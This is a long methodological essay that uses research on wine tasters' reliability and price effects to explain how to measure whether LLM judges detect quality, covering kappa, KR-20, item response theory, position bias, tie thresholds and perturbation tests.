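Bodington found that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. For a panel of four, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average score a reliability of 0.63 when the correlation between judges is 0.3, and 0.80 when it is 0.5. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines, though the gain was less clear for whites. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share, so if they all overrate dark reds, the panel's average for those wines will also be too high.

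Much of the evidence for expertise comes from tasks with larger differences and definite answers. Alexander points to the 2017 blind-tasting match between Oxford and Cambridge, in which the top scorers identified the grape and country of four wines out of six. Someone guessing with a one in ten chance on each wine would get four or more right about once in 800 attempts. Luck is somewhat more likely than that suggests because the top scorers were the best of a group, but people who did well on the reds also tended to do well on the whites. In another study he cites, experts gave higher ratings for oaky smell to wines that contained more of certain compounds linked to oak. That study compared the ratings with a chemical measurement, so it tested more than whether the experts agreed with one another.

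Expert tasters can do poorly even on questions with definite answers. Alexander describes a blind tasting of seven sparkling wines in which both experts and social drinkers were bad at identifying which ones were made mostly from white grapes. Most of the wines were blends, which may have made the task harder. The tasters also had no consistent preference for a £400 champagne over an £18 one.

### Can drinkers taste what critics describe?

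The accounting professor Roman Weil tested whether ordinary wine drinkers notice the differences that critics report. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) summarises his first two experiments, both triangle tests, in which tasters try to pick the odd glass out of three. In the first, the wines in each pair differed only in vintage. The critic Robert Parker had rated one vintage "excellent" or better and the other from "average" to "appalling". Tasters found the odd glass 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and their success came entirely from wines from Pomerol, in Bordeaux. In the second, *Analysis of Reserve and Regular Bottlings* (2005), Weil compared a producer's reserve wine with its regular one, and tasters found the odd glass 40% of the time.

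The 41%, which Goldstein and colleagues call only marginally better than guessing, could reflect moderate sensitivity, because triangle tests make moderate sensitivity look poor. If all the pairs had been equally hard, 41% would imply a d' of about 0.95, enough to get 75% of paired comparisons right. Because some pairs were harder than others, tasters must have been more sensitive than that to the difference between the Pomerol vintages, and perhaps had very little sensitivity to the differences in the other pairs.

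Among the people who found the odd glass, about half preferred the wine with the better rating. Many of them had probably guessed, so this even split doesn't show that people who could taste the difference didn't care for what critics value. The older correction for guessing is crude, but it implies that only about 28% of the correct answers in the vintage experiment came from tasters who detected the difference. Even if all of those tasters had preferred the better vintage, and the guessers had split evenly, only 64% of the people who answered correctly would have preferred it.

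In *Debunking Critics' Wine Words*, Weil (2007) gave drinkers another triangle test, along with one critic's descriptions of the two wines. About half found the odd glass, and 51% of those matched the descriptions to the right wines. By the same correction, half of the drinkers who found the odd glass had detected a difference and the rest had guessed. If all the detectors had matched the descriptions correctly and the guessers had guessed again, the figure would have been 75%. Telling the wines apart was evidently not enough to recognise which one the critic was describing. The critic's language may be at fault, or the drinkers may not have learned it.

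Preference is also different from quality. A taster can recognise that a wine is well made and still prefer another because of its style. Weil also found that drinkers' preference for reserve wines grew as the wines aged, so the result of a tasting depends partly on the wines' age.

### Ratings when the price is hidden

Goldstein and colleagues looked for a relationship between price and enjoyment in 17 blind tastings held in the US in 2007 and 2008. The 506 participants gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150. Neither the person pouring nor the person tasting knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine "bad", "okay", "good" or "great" before discussing it, and the researchers coded these ratings from 1 to 4.

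People without wine training liked expensive wines slightly less than cheaper ones. Their ratings fell by 0.048 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the price. On a 100-point scale, a wine that cost ten times as much as another would get about four points less. Among the 12% of participants with some training, such as a sommelier course, the more expensive wine would get about seven points more. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters' ratings rose with price was weaker (p = 0.095).

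Price explained very little in either case. Price and training together accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding a term for each taster's general generosity raised the figure to 18%. Differences in generosity between tasters, which Cao and Stokes call bias, therefore explained far more of the variation than the price of the wine did.

This doesn't directly test whether tasters can tell wines apart. Their ratings might be unrelated to price because they can't tell cheap wine from expensive wine, or because they notice the difference but disagree about which they prefer. Price also reflects reputation and scarcity, so it is a poor gold label for quality. A 2011 test by the psychologist Richard Wiseman has a similar limitation. In the report that Alexander quotes, 578 people distinguished wines under £5 from wines over £10 only 53% of the time for whites and 47% for reds.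 To succeed, they had to taste a difference and also know which taste went with the higher price.

### Changing what tasters believe

Researchers can measure the influence of price by serving the same wine and changing what tasters are told about it. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they tasted wine. The participants believed that they were tasting different wines at different prices, but some of the wines were the same. One was presented as both a $45 bottle and a $5 bottle. People reported that the same wine was more pleasant at the higher price, and activity also increased in frontal brain areas associated with pleasure.

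Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues later used a similar design in *How context alters value* (2017) and found the same effect on pleasantness. They linked it to the brain's valuation system and the anterior prefrontal cortex. These results suggest that people do more than report what they think they ought to like. However, the brain activity might partly reflect pleasure at drinking something expensive rather than a change in taste.

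Varying when tasters receive information is another way to test whether it changes their experience or only what they report. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tasted beer containing vinegar. Those who learned about the vinegar before tasting rated the beer significantly lower than those who learned about it after tasting but before rating it. Both groups had the same information when they rated the beer, so the difference must have arisen during or soon after tasting.

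In *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, Almenberg and Dreber (2011) varied both the price of a wine and when tasters learned it. Disclosing a high price before the tasting raised ratings considerably, but only among women. Disclosing a low price didn't lower ratings. Because the effect appeared in only one subgroup, it needs replication, particularly if the researchers didn't predict it.

Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, found the opposite pattern, with a low price having the clearer effect. He poured two glasses of white wine in front of each participant from identical bottles, one in a brown paper bag and the other with its label and price tag showing, and asked which wine they preferred. When the visible price was $50, 59% chose the wine from the visible bottle. When it was $5, only 26% did. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.78 more for the visible $50 wine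 than for the same wine from the bagged bottle, and $2.19 less for the visible $5 wine.

Goldstein concludes that a low price repels people more strongly than a high price attracts them, but his sample is too small to establish this. The $50 group had only 18 people, and their preference did not differ significantly from an even split. The $5 result was 24 percentage points from an even split and the $50 result was 9 points from it, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 14. The 53 participants were economics students and professors at Berkeley, and they saw the price and label together, so either could have influenced them. They also could not say that the wines were equal. Each participant therefore had to prefer one of two identical wines, and only an overall preference for one bottle across participants indicates an effect.

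None of Goldstein's participants asked whether the two wines were the same. In *Make wine shine*, Masset and Raub (2022) also served the same wine several times with different information about its price, expert rating or prestige, and nobody identified the repeats. This is weaker evidence against the tasters than it seems, because people who expect different wines have little reason to look for duplicates. In a same-different test, they would have to judge directly whether two wines were the same.

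Colour can have a similar effect to price. Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001), in *The Color of Odors*, asked 54 wine students at the University of Bordeaux to describe a white wine and a red one. A week later, they served the white wine again next to a glass of the same wine coloured with an odourless red dye. The students described the dyed wine in terms typical of red wine.

Newspapers have often presented this experiment as proof that experts can't tell red wine from white. Alexander points out that the participants were undergraduates, and that they were asked to divide a list of descriptions between two glasses, not to say whether each wine was red or white. A student who thought neither wine smelled red might still have assigned the red-wine words to the red-looking glass. He also cites a study in which students who didn't know the colour of the wines ranked them by berry aroma,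 and did much better than chance. So a wine's smell carries some information about its colour, which the students in the dye experiment may have ignored or been unable to express.

Bodington describes an experiment by Ashton in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they were Californian, and Californian wines lower when told they were from New Jersey. Alexander reports a study in which drinkers tasted wines from relabelled bottles. Even those who had taken a wine course rated the wines by the label, not by what was in the bottle.

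Hiding the label doesn't remove every cue. Judges at the California State Fair taste blind, but Bodington notes that their forms list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar. He also cites a study in which lighting colour and the type of music affected the ratings given by more than 3,000 novices. The scoring system can also affect ratings. Bodington and a colleague examined 8,400 ratings on the international scale and found unusually many just below the thresholds for medals.

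### Two ways to follow the price

A taster may follow the price because the wines seem the same, or may be able to tell them apart and follow the price anyway. Suppose a tester switches the price tags on two wines, so the worse one appears more expensive. Mia and Tom each choose between them many times, and both choose the worse wine 80% of the time. Without the tags, Mia chooses the better wine 50% of the time, and Tom chooses it 90% of the time.

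Mia can't taste the difference, so the price is the only information she has. Tom can taste it well, with a d' of about 1.8, but the price affects him much more than it affects Mia and overrides what he tastes. If a price tag adds to the impression a wine makes, it must raise that impression by about 1.2 units of noise to explain Mia's choices and 3.0 to explain Tom's. Hiding the price would make Tom a good judge, but Mia would have to guess.

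Goldstein's half-blind tasting allows a rough estimate of the effect of a real price tag and label. In it, 26% of tasters chose the visible $5 wine, which on the same assumption implies that the tag and label lowered their impression of it by about 0.9 units. If the wine in the $5 bottle had been better than the hidden one, with a d' of 1, tasters would have chosen it 76% of the time in a blind test but about 53% of the time with the tag and label visible. A tester might then have concluded that they couldn't tell the wines apart.

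Experiments that serve the same wine at different prices can measure how much price sways people's ratings, but not whether those people can tell wines apart, because there is no difference to detect. Experiments that switch labels use different wines, but they can test this ability only if the same people also taste the wines without labels.

At the 1976 Judgment of Paris, French experts tasted French and Californian wines blind and ranked a Californian wine first in both the red and white categories, which almost nobody expected. The reputation of French wine was evidently not a reliable guide to which wines they would prefer. But a surprising winner doesn't prove that the judges could tell differences in quality, since noisy scores can also produce one. Bodington notes that the organisers never disclosed the order of the wines, so nobody can check whether it affected the result.

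In the field experiment *Price Information Influences the Subjective Experience of Wine* (2021), 140 people tasted a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive wine with true prices, false prices or no prices. Even without price information, they rated the more expensive wines as more intense in taste, so they could detect some difference between the wines. But a falsely high price made people rate the cheap wine as more pleasant, while a falsely low price did not reduce the expensive wine's pleasantness ratings.

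The wines didn't all seem the same to these tasters, so that can't be the whole reason they relied on the price. But intensity and pleasantness are separate judgements, and someone can notice that one wine is stronger without being able to say which is better. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* reports a brain-scanning study of wines that differed in alcohol level but were chosen because people found them equally pleasant. Participants gave the wines nearly identical ratings, but parts of their brains responded differently to the two alcohol levels. Equal ratings therefore don't prove that a taster has detected no difference. To find that out, a tester has to ask the taster to tell the wines apart.

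## Why does agreement not show that a judge discriminates?

The usual defence of LLM judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. This defence goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared LLM verdicts on chatbot answers with those of 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users. Strong models of the time agreed with people in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This suggested that a cheap LLM judge could replace a human one in such comparisons, but not that either could detect quality.

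### What the coefficients measure

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high simply because both judges favour one verdict. Two judges who each approve 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if each judge gave verdicts randomly at that judge's usual rates. The two random judges would have a kappa of about 0. If judges choose between two answers and pick each position half the time, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

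Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It isn't affected by a constant difference in generosity, so a judge who always scores two points below another correlates perfectly with that judge. Two judges' scores can also correlate across many prompts even if one judge can't rank answers to the same prompt.

None of these statistics shows why two judges agree. Suppose a person and an LLM judge each independently pick the longer of two answers 90% of the time, whatever its quality, and longer answers are no better on average. They will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), but each will pick the better answer only half the time. Two judges who each pick the better answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, will also agree on 82% of pairs. Kappa is 0.64 in both cases if the longer answer and the better answer each come first half the time.

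Agreement does limit how accurate two judges can be when each pair has exactly one better answer. On the 18% of pairs where they disagree, one judge is right and the other is wrong. On the other 82%, both are right or both are wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

On MT-Bench, judges and humans could plausibly agree because both rely on surface features. Chen and colleagues' predictors matched 67% of the benchmark's human votes using surface form alone. The 67% and the 80% agreement may cover different votes, but 67% is a more demanding baseline than the 50% expected from guessing.

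### A perfect scorer with the same reliability

Some evaluators calculate a reliability statistic from the judge's verdicts alone, which requires no human labels. One such statistic, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient (KR-20), comes from educational testing. It measures whether pupils who get one question right tend to get the others right. For an LLM judge with a checklist, each answer takes the place of a pupil and each checklist item takes the place of a question. With K items,

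KR-20 = [K / (K − 1)] × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²]

where pⱼ is the share of answers credited with item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the items are unrelated, s² is about equal to the sum above it and KR-20 is about 0. If some answers contain most of the items and others contain few, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises towards 1.

Zhu calculated KR-20 for the constructed science answers, where the correct verdict on every item was known. There were 210 answers to 15 questions, each with a ten-item checklist, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of them. It was wrong on 4.72% of items. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels. Since a perfect judge would have scored almost the same, 0.522 does not measure the judge's ability.

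The match is partly a coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. The 95% interval for the difference between the two values runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so the errors may have had a modest effect in either direction.

Zhu then simulated different sets of answers while keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%. Each answer had its own probability of containing any given item, drawn from a range centred on 50%. When every answer had a probability of exactly 50%, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When the probabilities ranged from 10% to 90%, it averaged 0.68.

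The algebra shows why. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which also gave the reliability of wine panels, KR-20 is approximately Kr/[1 + (K − 1)r], where r is now the average correlation between items. In the simulation, r works out at

r = (1 − 2e)² w² / 3

where e is the judge's error rate and w is the width of the range of probabilities. If w is 0, r is 0 even for a perfect judge, because knowing that an answer contains one item says nothing about whether it contains the others. A judge that errs 10% of the time on a set with a width of 0.6 has the same r, 0.077, as one that errs 20% of the time on a set with a width of 0.8. The simulated values of KR-20 were 0.451 and 0.457.

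Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. It also explains why the correlation between a wine judge's repeated scores falls when the wines are more alike.

Two other statistics from educational testing have a similar problem. The dependability index compares how far answers' true and observed scores lie from the pass mark, using a ratio of squared distances. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the verdict from a much larger pool of checklist items. Zhu reports these results for a pass mark of five items:

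| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 (no pass mark) | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Pass-or-fail decisions that were correct | 0.928 | 1 |

Although the judge made errors, it scores higher than the error-free labels on both of these statistics. The 92.8% also leaves out the 30 answers without usable verdicts, and counting those as errors lowers it to 79.5%. The exact values come from one judge on an artificial task, but the problem would arise with any judge, because these statistics partly measure variation among the answers and checklist items.

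### Separating the judge from the answers

Item response theory, also from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions separately from the ability of pupils. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven LLM judges. They gave each judge four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. In their model, the probability that version p gives answer j a score of at least k is

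P(score ≥ k) = 1 / {1 + exp[−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)]}

Here θ is the quality of the answer, α is how sharply that version of the prompt separates good answers from bad ones, and the βs are the thresholds for each score. α corresponds roughly to sensitivity in signal detection theory, and the βs to the criterion. All four versions share the same θ for each answer, so researchers can separate the effects of wording from differences between answers.

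However, θ comes entirely from the judge's own scores. If a judge rewards length under all four wordings, θ will partly measure length, and a high α will show that the judge detects length well. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explicitly capture biases towards longer answers or particular positions.

They found that judges of AI-generated images can be reliable without agreeing with people. They calculated marginal reliability, which is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. It was between 0.80 and 0.96 for images, but the correlation between the judges' scores and people's was close to zero. The judges were fairly precise, but apparently measured something other than what people were rating.

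A many-facet Rasch model compares several judges at once. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used 1,600 news summaries rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted one model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 small open-weight LLM judges. The log-odds of a summary getting a score of c + 1 instead of c are

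θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the judge, δ is the severity of scoring on that dimension, and τ is the difficulty of moving up from score c. Severity is the opposite of the generosity that Cao and Stokes call bias in wine judges. The model gives every judge the same slope, so it doesn't estimate how well each one discriminates. Cong and colleagues also used only one prompt, so their results say nothing about the effect of wording.

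The reliability of the quality estimates was 0.948 for the LLM panel and 0.859 for the human panel. If both panels had measured the same thing and differed only because of noise, their estimates would have correlated at about 0.90 (√(0.948 × 0.859)). The actual correlation was 0.37, so the panels must have responded partly to different things.

The same LLM judges can also look mediocre or fairly good depending on which people's ratings of the summaries are the standard. The rank correlation between the seven largest LLM judges and all eight people was 0.41. It rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues dropped the five crowd workers and kept the three experts.

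The two panels also had difficulty with different items. The researchers measured how far each panel's ratings strayed from what its model predicted, and called a rating task hard for a panel if this distance was above that panel's overall median. For factual consistency, 75% of the tasks were hard for the LLM panel and 51% for the human panel. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Such results could help a developer decide which items to send to people. But this measure doesn't detect shared errors, so a summary that all 17 LLM judges overrated on every dimension could still count as easy.

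### Does a reliability below 0.7 mean a judge is incapable?

Choi and colleagues treat a marginal reliability above 0.7 as acceptable, and a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that marginal reliability also depends on how much the answers vary. A judge with a reliability of 0.8 on one set of answers would drop to 0.5 on a set half as varied if the uncertainty stayed the same, so whether it passed the 0.7 threshold would depend on which set it judged.

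Some of Choi and colleagues' results support this objection. When the judges rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, all seven had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. This criterion allowed only two scores, and if nearly every reply was understandable, even a very good judge would have had a low reliability. The rating scale also matters. GPT-4o's reliability for the naturalness of replies was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale, so the lower value can't have reflected a fundamental limit of the model.

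Marginal reliability can still be useful for comparing judges on the same answers. When judges rated the factual consistency of the same summaries, it ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o. Differences in the summaries' range can't explain that gap, because every judge rated the same set. But the judge with the higher reliability isn't necessarily more accurate.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

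Low agreement can also be misleading. The limit on accuracy described earlier assumes that each item has exactly one correct verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater may consider several verdicts reasonable.

Suppose people and two LLM judges label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Sixty comments are clear cases. Either label is reasonable for the other 40, but people who have to choose one call them "not toxic". Judge A labels all the clear cases correctly and calls the borderline ones "toxic", so it agrees with people 60% of the time. Judge B gets 20 of the clear cases wrong but calls the borderline ones "not toxic", so it agrees with people 80% of the time. A developer who selects the judge with the higher agreement will choose B, although only B made errors.

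Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The standard method, which uses a single label from each rater, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the fuller ratings.

Researchers can't generally recover the missing information from single labels. Guerdan and colleagues show this with a public set of online comments, where raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" weren't asked whether they would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, decisions by Claude Sonnet 3.5 about which comments to remove matched the human standard 61% of the time, and those by Mistral Small matched it 6% of the time. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 100% for Mistral Small. Which judge is better therefore depends on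 how many of these raters would also have accepted "toxic".

Even with rating indeterminacy, a verdict that hardly any rater would accept counts against a judge. The fuller ratings record only what people find reasonable, so they don't correct mistakes that people share.

### Which questions need gold labels?

Whether a judge can detect quality is a question about its verdicts and the truth, so answering it requires gold labels. Other questions need less. This table extends one by Zhu:

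| Question | Statistic | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge right? | Accuracy | Gold labels |
| Can it tell good answers from bad ones, and is it strict or lenient? | Hit and false-alarm rates, d' and c | Gold labels |
| Does it give the same verdicts as people? | Agreement, kappa or correlation | Human ratings |
| Does the wording of the prompt change its verdicts? | Variance between wordings | Several wordings |
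| Is it stricter than other judges? | Rasch severity | Several judges scoring the same answers |
| Do the checklist items rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | The judge's verdicts |
| Would a pass or fail survive a different sample of checklist items? | Livingston-Lewis accuracy | The judge's verdicts |

Running the same prompt twice doesn't test the effect of wording. In a pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores both times, which would make its reliability a perfect 1 whether or not the scores were right. Trying different wordings is more informative, but a precise estimate of reliability requires more than a few. Zhu simulated studies with 210 answers and three wordings, using a judge whose scores changed only with the wording. The reliability coefficient averaged 0.865, but in the middle 90% of studies it ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

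A team that can get gold labels for only some of its answers can calculate each coefficient twice on those answers, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the labels. The second value is the score a perfect judge would get. The team can also use the labels to calculate how often the judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones.

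## How well do LLM judges detect differences in quality?

Usami and colleagues tested LLM judges on pairs of identical answers and on a quality ladder, in which each answer is better than the one below it. They also swapped the order of answers within pairs to see whether this changed the verdicts.

### Identical pairs, the ladder and the order swap

Usami and colleagues call a judge's preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the small current that light sensors produce even in the dark. A judge with no dark current calls every identical pair a tie.

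In the first study, three small models stated no preference in all 40 trials with ordinary text. But Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, stated a preference in all 80 trials with blank answers. Pooling the 120 trials would give it a dark current (the share of these trials in which it stated a preference) of 67%, even though it had none on ordinary text. A developer whose system never sends blank answers to the judge could ignore that figure.

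Exact copies may be an easy test because a model can detect that the texts match, so the researchers also used 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. They showed each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer both times | Same position both times | Preference in one order, tie in the other | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
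| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama always stated a preference, but in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position after the answers were swapped, which means it chose a different answer. Without the swap, those verdicts would have looked like clear preferences for one answer. Qwen2.5 14B stated a preference almost as often, but in 27 pairs it chose the same answer in both orders. Those 27 verdicts aren't necessarily errors, because two answers can meet the same requirements and still differ in clarity.

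The quality ladder had ten tasks with five requirements each, and an answer one step higher met one more requirement. When two answers were one step apart, Llama chose the better one 61% of the time, Qwen2.5 32B 94% and Qwen2.5 14B 100%. When the answers were five steps apart, all three judges chose the better one every time. Position therefore decided Llama's verdicts when the answers were equal, and lost its influence as the gap in quality grew.

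Llama may have been much better at detecting a single missing requirement than its 61% accuracy suggests. If it always favoured the same position, 118 of its 120 verdicts on the equal pairs would have gone to that position, which implies a bias of about 2.1 standard deviations of the difference between two impressions. To be right 61% of the time despite that bias, it would need a d' of about 1.9, enough to get 91% of pairs right if position had no effect.

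### When a judge calls a real difference a tie

Usami and colleagues based their main study on 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels some answers as preferred and others as rejected. For each prompt, they showed the judge two copies of the preferred answer, and separately the preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length. Qwen2.5 32B had no false preferences on identical pairs under either judging prompt, but its correct choices on the other pairs fell from 82.4% to 58.8% under the strict prompt. A developer who tested it only on identical pairs would have approved both judging prompts.

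The counts show where the correct choices went. Each row covers 204 verdicts, because the judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | d' | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

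(One strict verdict from Qwen2.5 was unreadable.) The last two columns are estimates from the counts. They assume that a judge states a preference only when its impressions of the two answers differ by more than some gap, τ. If Pc is the share of correct choices and Pw the share of wrong ones, then

d' = [z(Pc) − z(Pw)] / √2

τ = −[z(Pc) + z(Pw)] / √2

Qwen2.5's d' barely changed between the neutral and strict prompts, but its required gap rose from about zero to 0.8 units of noise. When it stated a preference, it was right 83% of the time under the neutral prompt and 88% under the strict one. Most of the lost choices therefore seem to come from a higher threshold. But success fell from 87.3% to 46.1% in one order and only from 77.5% to 71.6% in the other, so a single required gap describes this judge only roughly.

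Qwen3.6 declared more ties under the strict prompt, but it also made more wrong choices (28, up from 23). A higher threshold alone can explain the extra ties but not the extra wrong choices. The increase in wrong choices is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that stricter wording affects only the threshold. Usami and colleagues likewise say that their data can't separate a threshold change from a loss of sensitivity.

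Stricter wording hurt some judges very little. On the same 102 pairs, two newer models, Qwen 3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, made the correct choice 87% to 91% of the time, and the strict prompt lowered their accuracy by only 1.0 and 2.5 percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases (2%). This rate, its dark current, has an upper confidence bound of 6%, so the test did not show that it was below the researchers' limit of 5%.

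More powerful judges can still declare ties instead of choosing the better answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) used increasingly strict prompts to stop judges from favouring worse answers that had citations. Under the strictest prompt, the rate at which judges chose a better answer without citations fell by 89 percentage points for Claude and 98 points for GPT-5.5. A different procedure recovered much of the loss, so the strict prompt must have kept the judges from giving verdicts they were able to give.

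Judges that agree with people almost equally well can also differ in strictness. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had similar agreement with legal experts (kappas of 0.726 and 0.715). But Gemini wrongly rejected more than three checklist items for each one it wrongly accepted, while GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected about 1.3. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 as its judge because an answer must pass every item, so one-sided errors add up. For example, a judge that wrongly rejected 5% of satisfied items independently would pass only about 60% of perfect answers on a ten-item checklist.

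### A good overall score can hide a weak area

Usami and colleagues then tested another model, Qwen3.5 35B, on 485 new prompts. It had no false preferences on identical pairs, and under the strict prompt it chose the preferred answer in 773 of 970 verdicts (80%). It passed both of their tests.

However, the judge was right in only 58 of 154 verdicts (38%) on pairs about following precise instructions, compared with 88% on all other pairs. Ties count as misses, so 38% doesn't mean that it did worse than a coin toss. The neutral prompt raised the figure to 91 of 154 (59%), still far below its score on the other pairs. The judge's overall pass is therefore little help in deciding whether to use it to check that answers follow exact instructions.

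Judges did much better on code. The researchers generated 96 small programming problems, each with a correct program, an equivalent program written differently, and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in all, so the gold labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Three judges called every pair of identical or equivalent programs a tie. When one program was faulty, gpt-oss-120b always chose the correct one, and Qwen 3.8 did so about 96% of the time under the neutral prompt and 95% under the strict one.

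This is good evidence that a judge can avoid false preferences and still notice real faults. But the problems came from only eight simple templates, so near-perfect scores on them are weak evidence that a judge would do as well on large programs.

A judge can also be unusable because of how it writes its verdicts. Devstral Small 2 broke the required format in 211 of its 612 replies by wrapping them in code formatting. An earlier study excluded gpt-oss-20b because 33 of its 612 replies were unreadable, even though it chose the better answer 98% of the time under the neutral prompt.

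### Why temperature is a poor threshold control

A developer who wants to make a judge stricter without changing its sensitivity might try adjusting its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. This might work because temperature changes how the model turns its internal scores into a response without changing the scores themselves. Cacioli tested the idea on three small models, which answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures.

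Cacioli measured the sensitivity of models' confidence in their own answers, not of their verdicts on other systems' answers. The study calculated confidence from the probabilities a model gave to its words, and measured sensitivity with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If temperature moved only the threshold (the criterion), AUC would stay the same.

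As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, AUC increased by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and question set, and the criterion moved from about −2.9 to −1.4. The models also gave fewer right answers, with one falling from 59.2% correct to 33.6%. Higher temperatures changed the models' answers and spread out their confidence, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate, so the higher AUC doesn't mean that the models had more knowledge.

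Changing an LLM judge's temperature doesn't change the answers it reviews, so the effect on sensitivity could be different. But it would still change more than the threshold, mainly by adding noise to the verdicts. Suppose a judge gives one-word verdicts, with a 90% chance of approving any good answer and a 20% chance of approving any flawed one. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of each verdict, which moves the chances to 75% and 33%. The judge's d' falls from 2.1 to 1.1, while c moves only from −0.2 to −0.1. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

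*A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes a more direct method, in which researchers ask the judge for a graded score and then move the pass mark to get a range of thresholds from the same set of verdicts. They can then compare two judges at the same level of stability instead of at their default thresholds. The method depends on how many different scores the judge uses, because a judge that uses only three leaves few places to put the pass mark.

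### Damaging an answer and watching the score

A pairwise benchmark measures whether a judge prefers the better answer, but often doesn't show which faults the judge detected. In a more targeted test, researchers make an answer worse in a known way and check whether the judge detects the change.

In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged good answers by deleting their last sentences, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or padding the text with repetition. Qwen2.5 7B, a small judge, preferred the original over the damaged version 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. When the two answers were shown in the opposite order, it gave the same verdict on 63% of the English pairs but only 48% of the Swahili ones. Each language had only ten original answers, so the differences between languages are uncertain. Some of the edits may not have made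 the answers worse, since cutting the last sentences of a rambling answer can improve it.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that produces such tests for any LLM judge. The tool can rewrite an answer so that it breaks the rules it should follow, or change only the answer's layout, wording or length. It can also edit transcripts of AI agents at work. In one test, four judges reviewed 16 transcripts edited to satisfy a rubric (the written criteria for judging) and 16 edited to violate it.

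Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 15 of the good transcripts but caught only 11 of the violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12 and caught 14. Their sensitivity (d') was 2.0 and 1.8, and their bias (c) was −0.5 and 0.2, so they differed more in leniency than in sensitivity. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each accepted 15 and caught 14, for a d' of 2.7. With so few transcripts, two or three different verdicts could change the ranking. People had to correct the edits in 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to contain violations, so producing realistic violations automatically is still difficult.

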